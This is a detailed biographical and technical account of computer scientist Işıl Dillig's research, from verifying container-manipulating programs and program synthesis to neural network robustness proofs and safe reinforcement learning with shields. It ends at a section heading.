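# Işıl Dillig: career and research

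## Studies at Stanford and the doctoral thesis, 2002–2011

Işıl Dillig is a computer scientist who works on proving programs correct and on generating them automatically. She is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and became chair of its Department of Computer Science in August 2026 (Davidson, *Steering the Future of Computer Science*, 2026). *Işıl Dillig Named 2025 ACM SIGPLAN Robin Milner Young Researcher* (Koba, 2025) credits her with foundational work in program analysis, formal verification and program synthesis. SIGPLAN is the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. It runs the conferences PLDI, POPL and OOPSLA, where Dillig has published much of her work.

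Dillig comes from Istanbul, where she attended high school at Robert College. Her homepage lists two prizes from the school in 2002, one for mathematics. She then moved to the United States to study at Stanford. She had seen little computer science before that. In a UT Austin interview, *Computer Science Researcher Aims to Automate Software Development* (2022), she recalls discovering it by accident in an introductory class as a sophomore. She made it her major and was soon doing research. In her doctoral thesis, *Precise and Automatic Verification of Container-Manipulating Programs* (2011), Dillig wrote that the Stanford professor Alex Aiken introduced her to program analysis and had mentored her since her undergraduate years.

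She graduated in 2006. Stanford gave her the Wegbreit Award for that year's best honours thesis in computer science, the Firestone Medal for undergraduate research and the Terman Award in engineering. She stayed for the PhD, with Aiken as her adviser. In her thesis, she thanks him for encouraging her when her papers "kept getting rejected". Her most frequent coauthor was Thomas Dillig. The two had published an article in a Stanford undergraduate journal on managing web content in 2005, and they wrote nearly all the papers behind the thesis with Aiken.

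### Static analysis and its false alarms

Testing runs a program on some inputs, so it cannot rule out a failure on an input that nobody tried. Static analysis examines the code without running it, to find out what the program can do on any input. An analysis is sound if it covers every behaviour the program can have. A sound analysis misses no error of the kind it checks for, so if it reports none, it has verified the program, which means it has proved mathematically that no such error can occur.

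No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property, so an analysis that always finishes has to approximate. A sound analysis must consider every state the program can reach, and it usually includes some that the program can't. If an error lies among those extra states, the analysis reports a false alarm. For example, a program that doubles a whole number and crashes only if the result is 7 will never crash. But an analysis that records only that the result is a whole number can't rule out 7, so it reports a possible crash.

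A constraint solver, which is software that decides whether any values make a logical formula true, can remove such warnings. An SMT solver is a constraint solver that handles formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. Here the formula is "r = 2n and r = 7, with n a whole number". The solver finds that no n satisfies it, so the analysis drops the warning.

Dillig saw the key challenge in verification as finding overapproximations that were tight enough to give few false alarms but still practical to compute for programs of realistic size. She also wanted programmers to understand the reports. In 2012 she addressed this problem with abductive inference, which searches for a missing assumption that would complete a proof.

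Her first papers as a doctoral student were about Saturn, a program analysis system at Stanford. The publication list at UT Austin includes a technical report on it from December 2006 and a workshop overview from June 2007, both by Aiken and five coauthors, including both Dilligs. Dillig, Dillig and Aiken presented *Sound, Complete, and Scalable Path-Sensitive Analysis* at PLDI in June 2008. A path-sensitive analysis keeps track of the branch conditions under which each fact holds. Suppose a program opens a file only if a flag is set, and later closes it only if the same flag is set. An analysis that merges the branches must allow for the program closing a file it never opened. A path-sensitive analysis rules this out because it records that both steps depend on the same flag. *Communications of the ACM* published the work as a research highlight in August 2010, under the title *Reasoning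 About the Unknown in Static Analysis*.

### The symbolic heap

The thesis, dated November 2011, is about containers, which are data structures such as arrays, lists, maps and sets that hold a collection of elements. A program can put any number of elements into a container, so an analysis of the program needs a finite description of them. The standard description was a points-to graph. Its nodes stand for memory locations, and an edge from A to B means that A may hold B's address. A single "summary" node stands for all the elements of an array.

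This loses a lot of information about individual elements. If a loop copies array b into array a, the graph can record only that each element of a may point to whatever some element of b points to, not that a[3] matches b[3]. Writing to the array loses more precision. When one element changes, the analysis adds a new edge but can't delete the old ones, because they may still apply to other elements, so it mixes information about one element with information about the others.

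The heap is the part of memory where a program keeps data it creates while running. Dillig's symbolic heap still uses one node per array, but gives the node an index variable i and puts a logical condition on every edge. After the copying loop, the edge from a to the targets of b has the condition that the two indices are equal and lie within the array's bounds. The analysis handles a write with what the thesis calls a fluid update. For a[2] = c, it only has to add an edge from a to c under the condition i = 2, and add i ≠ 2 to the condition on every existing edge out of a.

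Often the index is uncertain. Suppose a program writes to a position between 0 and 4 that depends on some calculation too complicated to analyse. The condition 0 ≤ i ≤ 4 is then an overapproximation of what changed, and its negation would be an *under*approximation of what stayed the same, which is unsound. So each edge carries a pair of conditions, one for when it may hold and one for when it must:

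¬⟨may, must⟩ = ⟨¬must, ¬may⟩

Negating a pair negates each condition and swaps the two, and both remain correct. The write may change any element from position 0 to 4, but no particular element is certain to change, so its pair is ⟨0 ≤ i ≤ 4, false⟩. The negation is ⟨true, i < 0 or i > 4⟩, so any element may have kept its old value, and those from position 5 on must have.

The thesis's running example is a function that sends a buffer's high-priority packets, stored at the even positions below 2c, and sets each one to null (a pointer to nothing) if its transmission succeeds. Pass k of the loop handles position i = 2k, where 0 ≤ k < c. Eliminating k shows that only positions where i is even and 0 ≤ i < 2c may change. Because success depends on the network, the analysis cannot determine which packets will get through, but it can still prove that the function never sets an odd-numbered packet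 to null.

The graph still allows one location to have two values at once. Suppose each element of a is either null or the matching element of b, but it is unknown which. If a program reads a[k] into x and then again into y, the two values must be equal, yet the graph allows x to be null while y is not. Other analyses made a separate copy of the heap for each possibility, and the number of copies can grow exponentially. Dillig keeps one heap and gives the two edges contradictory conditions that together cover every case: δ(i) ≤ 0 for the element of b and δ(i) ≥ 1 for null. The solver assumes only that δ gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Both reads depend on δ(k), so x and y must agree. Additional axioms preserve whatever the original pair of conditions had established. Dillig points out in the thesis that, without this step, adding information about the heap's contents can reduce the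 number of facts an analysis can prove about the program.

Dillig tested all this in Compass, an analyser for C and later C++ programs that Thomas Dillig lists as a joint project. On 28 small programs that copy, swap, reverse or search arrays, Compass verified every correct program and reported the errors in the faulty ones, taking at most 0.16 seconds for each. It analysed five Unix command-line tools, totalling 3,356 lines, in 3.87 seconds with no false alarms, using two hand-written assumptions about the input. When Dillig had Compass treat each array's elements as indistinguishable, 85.4% of the checks failed.

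A harder test was OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login, with 26,615 lines of code. The full method took 261 seconds and reported four real errors and one false alarm. Tracking array contents without the one-value-per-location rule took 788 seconds and gave 154 false alarms. The rule speeds up the analysis because it lets the solver reject many formulas early. Using the rule without tracking array contents gave 195 false alarms, and using neither gave 968. The run needed some manual help, including stand-ins for system functions and one annotation about a global data structure.

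### From arrays to maps

The thesis handles arrays, lists and maps by converting each key to an abstract index and attaching the value to that index. For an array or a list, the index is the position. A map entry has no position that the program can rely on, so its index is pos(key), where pos is an unspecified function that never gives two keys the same index. The rest of the symbolic heap then applies to maps too.

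Suppose a map holds a valid pointer p under the key "a" and null under the key "b". A program looks up "a" and follows the pointer, which would crash the program if the pointer were null. An analysis that treats the map as a bag of values records only the set {p, null}. Any lookup could then return null, so the analysis gives a false alarm about "a". In the symbolic heap, the edge to p has the condition i = pos("a"), and the edge to null has i = pos("b"). Looking up "a" adds the condition i = pos("a"), so the result could be null only if pos("a") equalled pos("b"). The solver rules that out, which leaves only p, and the analysis gives no warning. It still correctly warns if the program looks up "b" and follows that pointer.

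Index variables also distinguish the objects that a single line of code creates on different passes through a loop. The analysis can therefore track nested containers, such as a map from each conference paper to its own list of review scores, and establish that changing one list does not change the others.

The method assumes that the containers are implemented correctly. Dillig annotated the C++ standard library's containers by hand, and proving that the library implements them correctly is a separate task. In *Precise Reasoning for Programs Using Containers*, the POPL 2011 paper behind this part of the thesis, Dillig, Dillig and Aiken defend this division by arguing that far more programs use containers than implement them, so annotating a few interfaces helps analyze many programs.

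In the thesis, Dillig tests the method on three C++ applications, checking for null pointers, memory leaks and use of deleted memory. The applications are LiteSQL, which connects C++ objects to a database; Inkscape, a drawing program whose widget library Dillig analysed; and Digikam, which manages photographs. The reported times are for one processor.

| Program | Lines of code | Real errors found | False alarms, tracking keys and positions | False alarms, containers as bags | Minutes, tracking / bags |
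|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteSQL | 16,030 | 5 | 2 | 79 | 4.5 / 5.8 |
| Inkscape widgets | 37,211 | 4 | 3 | 64 | 7.2 / 6.1 |
| Digikam | 128,318 | 28 | 9 | 271 | 45.1 / 44.3 |

Across the three programs, false alarms fell from 414 to 14, with almost no increase in running time. In Digikam, the share of reports that were real errors rose from about one in ten to three in four. Both columns come from Compass, with container reasoning on or off, so the comparison isolates the effect of that reasoning. Dillig chose applications that use containers heavily, so code that uses few of them would presumably benefit less.

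### Cuts-from-Proofs

Indices are whole numbers, so the analysis repeatedly uses its solver to check whether a set of linear inequalities has a whole-number solution. If fractions are allowed, a standard method called Simplex works well in practice. For whole numbers the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Cuts from Proofs*, by Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, presented a new method at the conference Computer Aided Verification in 2009, and the thesis includes a chapter on it.

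The equation 2x − 2y = 1 shows the difficulty. It has fractional solutions, such as x = 1/2, y = 0, but no whole-number ones, because the left side is always even when x and y are whole numbers. Branch-and-bound, an older technique, takes a fractional value and splits the problem around it, here into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. In the second branch, Simplex can return x = 1, y = 1/2. Splitting on y then leads to x = 3/2, y = 1, splitting on x leads to x = 2, y = 3/2, and so on. Each split removes a fractional point but doesn't address why the solutions are fractional. Limits on the size of x and y ensure that the search eventually ends, but it can be intractably slow.

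Cuts-from-Proofs uses the reason an equation has no whole-number solution to choose how to split the search. Dividing 2x − 2y = 1 by 2 gives x − y = 1/2. Since x − y must be a whole number, the solver splits the problem into the cases x − y ≤ 0 and x − y ≥ 1. Both contradict x − y = 1/2, so the search ends after one split.

With many inequalities, the troublesome equation is rarely obvious. When Simplex returns a fractional corner point, the algorithm treats the inequalities that meet there as equations and rewrites their coefficients in a standard triangular arrangement, the Hermite normal form. This either shows that the equations have a common whole-number solution or yields a single equation that follows from them and has no whole-number solution. Dillig and colleagues call such an equation a proof of unsatisfiability. Its coefficients have a common divisor g that does not divide the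 constant on the other side, so the algorithm divides the equation by g and splits the problem between the two whole numbers nearest the resulting constant, as above. If there is no such equation, or its coefficients are too large, the algorithm falls back on branch-and-bound. The limit on the coefficients guarantees that the algorithm terminates. In practice, more than 99% of these splits add almost no work, because one side is immediately found to be impossible.

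The thesis compares the speed of Mistral, the solver that the Dilligs built around this algorithm, with that of Yices, Z3, MathSAT and CVC3, the four leading competitors in the relevant category of the 2008 solver competition. The tests used more than 500 randomly generated systems of inequalities, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per run. With 25 variables, Mistral took 3.45 seconds on average, and Yices, the next fastest, took 347 seconds. With 35 variables, Mistral solved every system, in 28.11 seconds on average, while Yices finished 36% of them. Larger coefficients also slowed the other solvers more than Mistral. On systems of 10 variables with coefficients up to 50, Mistral took 1.6 seconds on average, and MathSAT, the next fastest, took 482 seconds.

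Dillig left out the competition's own problems because they mix inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", which would have made the core algorithms harder to compare. That is a fair reason, but the hundredfold lead over Yices was therefore measured on random systems of pure inequalities, and the results may differ for formulas from real programs.

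## William & Mary, Microsoft Research and the first years at UT Austin, 2012–2018

A year before Dillig finished her thesis, William & Mary, in Virginia, announced in *Isil and Thomas Dillig are to Join the Department of Computer Science* (2010) that both had accepted assistant professorships starting in spring 2012. Her biography on PLDI's *Student Research Competition Awards* page lists her at William & Mary for 2012–2013 and then as a researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge, in the United Kingdom, for 2013–2014.

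From there she moved to UT Austin as an assistant professor, though sources disagree about the date. In December 2014, Pena wrote in *New Faculty Profile* that Dillig had joined "last January", which implies January 2014, but Davidson gives 2013. By June 2018 she was an associate professor.

### Abductive inference

Someone has to read the code behind each error report and decide whether it is a false alarm. Often the analysis has already established nearly everything it needs for a proof and lacks a single fact. Abductive inference looks for that fact. Given known facts I and a goal G, it finds an assumption A that meets two conditions:

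- I and A together imply G.
- A is consistent with I, so both can be true at once.

Suppose the known fact I is x ≥ 0 and the goal G is x + y > 0. The fact doesn't imply the goal, because y could be −5. Adding the assumption y > 0 completes the proof. The consistency condition excludes assumptions such as x < 0, which contradicts I. Anything follows from a contradiction, so without this condition x < 0 would count as a solution.

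Assuming the goal itself is always a solution, but a trivial one. Useful solutions are simpler than the goal. Dillig's method looks for an assumption about as few variables as possible and, among those, the weakest one. To compute it, the method picks the variables to keep and finds which of their values guarantee the goal whatever the other variables are. If it keeps y, then x + y must be positive for every x ≥ 0. The hardest case is x = 0, so the answer is y > 0. Assuming y > 5 would also work, but it is stronger than the proof needs. If the method keeps x instead, no value of x ≥ 0 works for every y, so only x < 0 is left, which contradicts I.

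### Questions for the programmer

*Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference*, by Dillig, Dillig and Aiken (PLDI 2012), describes a tool that turns such assumptions into yes-or-no questions. For each error report, the tool solves two abduction problems. The first finds an assumption that would prove the program safe. If the answer to "does this always hold?" is yes, the report is a false alarm. The second finds an assumption that would prove the program fails. If the answer to "can this ever happen?" is yes, the bug is real.

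The paper's example is a short function that takes a flag and a whole number n ≥ 0. It sets k to n² if the flag is on and to 1 otherwise. A loop then counts i up from 0 to n + 1 and adds each value to j, which also starts at 0. The function then checks that k + i + j > 2n. The check always succeeds, but the analysis has no information about j. It has established only that n² is not negative and that i ends up greater than n.

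Abduction gives the assumption j ≥ n. Since k is at least 0 and i is at least n + 1, the sum is then at least 2n + 1. So the tool asks whether j is always at least n after the loop. The programmer doesn't have to think about k, i or the flag to see that it is, because j is the sum of the numbers from 1 to n + 1. To confirm a bug, the tool would have to ask whether i + j can be negative while the flag is off. The tool scores each question based on how many uncertain values it involves, and asks the one with the lower score first. If the programmer answers "no", the tool uses that answer to compute the next question.

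To test the method, Dillig and colleagues recruited 56 professional programmers through oDesk, a website for freelance work, and paid them $40 each. They excluded seven who wrongly answered a simple control question. The remaining 49 judged 11 error reports on programs of 66 to 363 lines. Five of the reports were real bugs and six were false alarms. For each report, participants were randomly assigned either to work unaided or to answer one to three questions from the tool.

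Unaided participants classified 32.9% of the reports correctly and 51.1% wrongly, and said they didn't know for the rest. They took 293 seconds on average. With the tool's questions, participants got 89.6% right and 7.3% wrong, in 55 seconds. One of the paper's authors had needed about half an hour to establish by hand that one of the reports, on the standard Unix program chroot, was a false alarm. The tool generated a single question about it, which a programmer could answer from three lines of code.

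The unaided score is worse than a coin toss, which suggests that these reports were unusually hard. Six of the 11 programs came from the group's own test suite, and the researchers had cut the others down to the relevant code, so the gain on everyday warnings could be smaller. Still, accuracy rose by at least 33 percentage points on each program. The method also relies on the programmer answering correctly, since a mistaken "yes" can dismiss a real bug.

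### Finding loop invariants

Some of the missing facts concern loops. In a June 2018 talk described on the PLDI website (PLDI, 2018), Dillig explained that program verifiers run without human help on code with no loops or recursion. For a loop, someone normally has to supply an invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. *Inductive Invariant Generation via Abductive Inference* (Dillig, Dillig and colleagues, OOPSLA 2013) used abduction to find invariants automatically.

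Suppose x and y start at 0, and a loop adds 1 to x and 2 to y while x < n. The goal is to prove that y ≥ n at the end. When the loop stops, x ≥ n, so the proof needs an assumption that, together with x ≥ n, implies y ≥ n. The weakest one that doesn't mention n is y ≥ x. This is true at the start and every pass preserves it, so it is an invariant and the proof is complete. If a candidate fails one of these checks, the tool, HOLA, strengthens it with another round of abduction or goes back and tries a different candidate.

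HOLA verified 43 of 46 small test programs, including 13 that none of the three rival tools could verify. The best rival, InvGen, verified 22. Twenty of the programs came from HOLA's own test suite, but HOLA also led on the other 26, verifying 25 to InvGen's 17. HOLA's search isn't guaranteed to terminate, and it didn't on the remaining three programs. *Ilinva* (2019), a later system by other researchers, also generates invariants by abduction and is designed to work with many programming languages.

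### The turn to program synthesis

Program synthesis generates a program from examples, natural language or a formal specification describing what it should do, whereas verification looks for a proof about an existing program. In the December 2014 profile, Dillig described a synthesis project that would let non-programmers automate tedious tasks. She called it "auto complete for programming".

Her main partner in this early synthesis work was Swarat Chaudhuri, who earned a bachelor's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, in 2001 and a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2007. Chaudhuri taught at Pennsylvania State University and then at Rice University, and moved to Austin in 2020, according to UT Computer Science. His UT Austin biography also lists him as a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. He and Işıl Dillig began publishing together in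 2014, with a paper by both Dilligs and Chaudhuri on generating the checks that keep a program's memory accesses safe, and they later worked on neural networks and safe learning.

*Synthesizing Data Structure Transformations from Input-Output Examples*, by Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig, presented a tool called λ² at PLDI in 2015. Excel 2013 already had a feature, FlashFill, that learned spreadsheet transformations from examples. λ² uses examples to generate programs that work on lists, trees and nested combinations of these, such as lists of lists.

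Take the example [1, 2] → [3, 4]. λ² goes through these steps:

1. It infers the type of the program. Both sides are lists of numbers, so it considers only programs that turn one such list into another.
2. It proposes outlines with gaps in them. One outline uses *filter*, which keeps the elements that pass some unknown test. Another uses *map*, which applies an unknown function f to every element.
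3. It discards outlines that cannot work. Filter can only return elements of the input, and 3 isn't one of them. Map is still possible. (If the example were [1, 1] → [2, 3], λ² would discard map too, because f would have to turn 1 into both 2 and 3.)
4. It derives examples for the gap. The map outline requires f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 4.
5. It tries expressions for f, from the simplest up. The expression f(y) = y + 2 fits, and λ² runs the finished program on the original example as a final check.

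For some outlines, λ² has to compare several examples. A *left fold* goes through a list one element at a time and updates a running result. Suppose the user wants to reverse a list and gives the examples [] → [], [0] → [0], [0, 1] → [1, 0] and [0, 1, 2] → [2, 1, 0]. The empty list shows that the running result starts as []. The examples for [0] and [0, 1] differ by one step, so the update must turn the result [0] and the new element 1 into [1, 0]. Putting each new element at the front does this. The deduction works only if the user supplies both a list and the same list without its last element. Otherwise λ² has to use trial and error.

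Many programs fit any given set of examples, including one that just lists each input with its output. λ² avoids such programs by giving every program a score, which is higher for those that branch into separate cases. It always works on the unfinished candidate with the lowest score, and filling a gap can only raise that score. The first complete program that fits the examples therefore has the lowest score of all those that fit.

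Feser and colleagues tested λ² on 41 tasks, mostly textbook exercises in functional programming, with a limit of 10 minutes each. It solved all of them, with a median time of 0.43 seconds, and 88% took less than a minute. One task was to list every way of picking one element from each of several lists. In 84 seconds, λ² produced the same program that David Barron and Christopher Strachey had published in 1966, which two later writers called "arrestingly beautiful". When the researchers stopped λ² from using types, it failed on more than 60% of the tasks. Without deduction, it was about six times slower on average.

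A coauthor had chosen the examples, and most tasks needed five or fewer. To imitate a less expert user, the researchers also generated examples at random. The median number needed rose to eight, and five tasks had no reliable solution even with 100 examples. The researchers blamed their crude generator. For instance, a random list rarely contains a random number, so the examples hardly ever show a membership test returning "true". This explanation seems plausible, but the study didn't include novices to confirm it.

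Swarat Chaudhuri, a coauthor of λ², calls it "broadly influential" in his research statement. It led to further joint work. *Synthesizing Transformations on Hierarchically Structured Data* (PLDI 2016), by Yaghmazadeh, Klinger and colleagues, handled tree-shaped data such as file directories by reducing each problem to one about lists. A year later, *Component-Based Synthesis of Table Consolidation and Transformation Tasks from Examples*, by Feng, Martins and colleagues, did the same kind of synthesis for tables. Their tool, Morpheus, writes programs in R, a language for statistics. It first generates an outline of a program, then uses an SMT solver to check whether any way of completing it could work.

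### Learning from failed candidates

λ² and Morpheus discard a candidate that can't work, but they may then spend time on another that fails for the same reason. Feng, Bastani and colleagues (2017), in *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning*, dealt with this in a tool called Neo. Dillig was a coauthor, and the work appeared at PLDI in 2018. The idea comes from constraint solvers, which record the cause of each dead end so that they don't run into it again.

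In the paper's example, a user has the scores [49, 62, 82, 54, 76] and wants the total of the best two, which is 158. Neo tries an outline that filters the list, takes some elements from the front of what remains and returns the first of them. Its developers have given it a short logical description of each operation. According to these descriptions, filtering a list or taking part of it can't raise the maximum, and the first element can't exceed the maximum. The result is therefore at most 82 however Neo fills the gaps, so the outline can't produce 158.

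Neo then extracts the part of each description that caused the failure. For the "take" step, all that mattered was that it can't raise the maximum. Sorting, reversing and filtering can't either, so replacing "take" with any of them would fail too. The same reasoning gives four interchangeable operations for the filtering step and four for the last step, where the first element, last element, minimum and maximum are all at most 82. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 outlines, so one failure rules out 63 others. The correct program ends with a sum, which avoids the problem.

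The 2017 preprint compares Neo with Morpheus on 50 difficult table tasks, and with DeepCoder, which uses a neural network to guide its search, on 100 list tasks. Each task had a five-minute limit. Feng and colleagues also ran Neo with learning from failures switched off to isolate its effect.

| Tasks | Earlier tool: solved, average time | Neo without learning | Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 table tasks | Morpheus: 64%, 68 s | 70%, 38 s | 90%, 19 s |
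| 100 list tasks | DeepCoder: 32%, 205 s | 56%, 199 s | 71%, 99 s |

On tables, most of the improvement over Morpheus came from learning. On lists, more than half of the improvement over DeepCoder did not depend on learning, probably because Neo used logical descriptions of the operations and DeepCoder didn't. DeepCoder was not publicly available, so the team tested its own reimplementation. For the 25 tasks that Neo solved only with learning, the researchers reran the version without learning for up to an hour. Learning made Neo 5.5 times faster on average on the table tasks and 4 times faster on the list tasks.

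Language models have since changed the task that Dillig compared to autocomplete. A user can now describe a program in ordinary language, and a model writes it in a general-purpose programming language. Nobody has to design a small language for the task first or describe its operations in logic, as Neo's developers did. But language models lack two guarantees that the earlier systems gave: λ² returns only programs that fit every example, and Neo reports failure only if its language contains no suitable program. Chaudhuri draws a similar contrast between OpenAI's Codex, an early language model for code, and Bayou, a 2018 system that combined a neural network with symbolic checks so that the Java code it generated would compile.

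## Research on neural networks, safe learning and language models, 2019–2026

In 2019 Dillig and Chaudhuri began publishing on neural networks, using overapproximation as Dillig had for ordinary programs. A neural network is also a program, but a person can't read its layers of arithmetic on learned numbers the way a programmer reads code. Its answer can also change when its input is altered too slightly for a person to notice. In a well-known example, a network recognises a photograph of a panda but labels the altered photograph a gibbon.

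### Proving robustness

A network is robust on a region of inputs if it gives the same answer for every input in that region. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) write such a property as a pair (I, K), where I is the region and K is the expected class. The network picks the class with the highest score, so the property holds if K has the highest score at every point of I.

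One of the paper's examples is a network with a single input x and two hidden values:

h₁ = max(x − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(2x + 1, 0)

score of class 0 = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1

score of class 1 = −h₁ + h₂ + 2

When x is at most 1, h₁ is 0 and class 1's score is exactly 1 higher than class 0's, so the network is robust for x between −1 and 1. It isn't robust for x between −1 and 2, because at x = 2 class 0 scores 8 and class 1 scores 6.

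The paper's tool, Charon, repeats three steps:

1. It searches for a counterexample. Starting from a point in the region, it follows the slope of the scores to make K's lead as small as possible. If another class catches up, the property is false and the search ends.
2. Otherwise it tries to prove the property by overapproximating the scores. The simplest way is to compute an interval for each value. For x between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 3, so class 0 scores between 1 and 4 and class 1 between 2 and 5. These intervals overlap, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Charon can also use zonotopes, shapes that record how values depend on each other. Both scores contain the same h₂, so it cancels out of the difference, and the proof succeeds.
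3. If it has neither a counterexample nor a proof, it cuts the region in two and starts again on each part.

Cutting makes the overapproximation tighter. In the example, intervals are enough once the pieces are a quarter of a unit wide. Cutting also helps the search. Between −1 and 2, a search that starts in the middle, at 0.5, has no slope to follow because the lead is constant up to x = 1. If Charon cuts at 0.5, a search from the middle of the right-hand part, at 1.25, goes straight to the counterexample.

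Charon learned how to choose between intervals and zonotopes, and where to cut, from 12 problems about a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. A bad choice wastes time but can't produce a false proof, since both kinds of overapproximation are sound. To guarantee that Charon stops, the researchers made it also report points where K's lead is tiny but still positive, so a reported counterexample may not be a real one.

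The tests used 602 problems on seven image classifiers. Six had between three and nine layers of 100 or 200 neurons, and the seventh was a small convolutional network. For each problem, a tool had 1,000 seconds to determine whether brightening some pixels could change the classifier's answer. Charon solved 59.7% more problems than the more precise of two versions of AI², an earlier tool that Chaudhuri had helped to develop. The team tested its own reimplementation of AI² because it had no access to the original. On the 585 problems that did not involve the convolutional network, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. It found 123 counterexamples, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal none.

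Those networks are small by today's standards. Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 on 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won both times. It also computes bounds and splits the problem when they are too loose, but it runs on graphics processors and uses much tighter bounds. A team at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

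The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (learned numbers), though some of the problems about it involve changing only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. One set of problems concerns text, but the proofs cover only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers for it. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

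### Shields

A robustness proof concerns one answer at a time, but a controller, such as one that steers a robot, makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation in which it makes the next. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Errors during training can do damage, so Dillig, Chaudhuri and their coauthors wanted controllers to be safe during training as well as afterwards.

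They used shields. A shield checks each action that the learned controller proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Suppose a robot is at position 9 and must not go past 10. The model of its environment is:

next position = position + action

The controller proposes an action of 3, which would take the robot from 9 to 12, past the limit of 10. The shield works backwards from the limit. Since 9 + action must be at most 10, the action must be at most 1, so the shield changes the 3 to 1, the closest safe value. The condition "action ≤ 1" is a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition before a step that guarantees the desired result after it.

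The proof holds only if the model is accurate. If the floor is slippery and the robot slides half a unit further than the model predicts, the shield still computes "action ≤ 1" and the robot ends up at 10.5. If the designer knows that the robot can slide by up to half a unit, the shield can allow for the worst case by requiring 9 + action + 0.5 ≤ 10, which limits the action to 0.5.

### A hand-written model

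In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) assume that someone has written down a worst-case model that includes everything that could happen next for every state and action. Their method, REVEL, is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with programs or logical rules.

REVEL's controller has a neural network, a simple backup controller that serves as the shield, and a set of states from which the backup is proven safe. The set plays the same role as a loop invariant. It contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the backup never takes the system out of it. The controller takes the network's proposed action if every possible result of that action lies in the set, and otherwise uses the backup's action.

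Earlier methods of this kind fixed the shield before training, and a cautious shield can keep the network from ever trying better actions. REVEL improves the shield as it goes:

1. It starts with a hand-built safe backup and trains a neural network to imitate it.
2. It improves the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the shield in place.
3. It builds a new backup that imitates the improved controller as closely as possible, choosing only among controllers that it can prove safe. Then it repeats the process.

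The backup consists of a few linear rules, each for its own part of the state space, which makes it practical to verify. REVEL never has to verify the neural network, a task that the verifiers of the time couldn't finish within half an hour for any of the networks in these tests.

The researchers tested REVEL on 10 control tasks, including balancing a pendulum, steering around obstacles and following another car, and wrote a worst-case model for each. They compared it with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, with an added penalty for unsafe states, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to limit violations. Both entered unsafe states during training on eight of the 10 tasks. CPO did so 9,906 times per run on the pendulum, and DDPG 4,956 times in car racing. REVEL's proof rules out such violations, provided that the model is right. Its controllers also performed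 as well as or better than DDPG's, or nearly so, on seven tasks, and outperformed a version of REVEL with a fixed shield on four. However, updating the shield added computing time, taking up an average of 87% of REVEL's training time on eight of the tasks.

The paper warns that users may believe their system is safe when they have described the environment or the safety property wrongly. In the robot example, one such mistake would be leaving the slippery floor out of the model.

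### A learned model

In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) removed the need for a hand-written model. Their method, SPICE, learns a model from the controller's experience and updates it throughout training. Before each action, SPICE approximates the model near the current state by a linear formula with an error margin, and computes the weakest precondition for several steps ahead.

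In the paper's example, a car has speed 0.9 and a limit of 1. Each step adds a tenth of the acceleration to the speed, with an error of up to 0.01. Call the next two accelerations a₀ and a₁. To stay within the limit after both steps, whatever the errors, they must satisfy:

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

So a₀ can be at most 0.9, and a₀ + a₁ at most 0.8. If the car can coast but not brake, a₁ can't be negative, so SPICE reduces a proposed acceleration of 1 to 0.8. Looking only one step ahead would have allowed 0.9, and the car might then have broken the limit on the next step even while coasting.

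Because the model is learned, the guarantee is only probabilistic. For example, if each prediction falls within its error margin with probability 99%, the controller is still safe after five steps with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%, provided SPICE's planning horizon is longer than five steps. The guarantee also assumes that the linear formula is a sound approximation of the learned model. It doesn't cover the first round of training, when SPICE has no model yet and the controller acts without a shield.

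SPICE was tested on the same tasks as REVEL and compared with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, which uses a neural network to predict whether an action is safe. The table gives the number of safety violations during training and omits two tasks on which no method had any violations.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
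| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than CSC-MBPO, averaging the ratios across tasks. The advantage over CPO is consistent, but the advantage over CSC-MBPO depends almost entirely on the mountain car and the first obstacle task. On the other six tasks, the same calculation gives a reduction of only about 8%, and SPICE did worse than CSC-MBPO on three of them. The researchers suggest two reasons for the weaker results, the crude linear approximation and the short lookahead, which can miss dangers that develop slowly. SPICE also had more than a thousand violations on the pendulum, which shows how much safety in REVEL depended on hand-written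 models.

### Recovering without stopping

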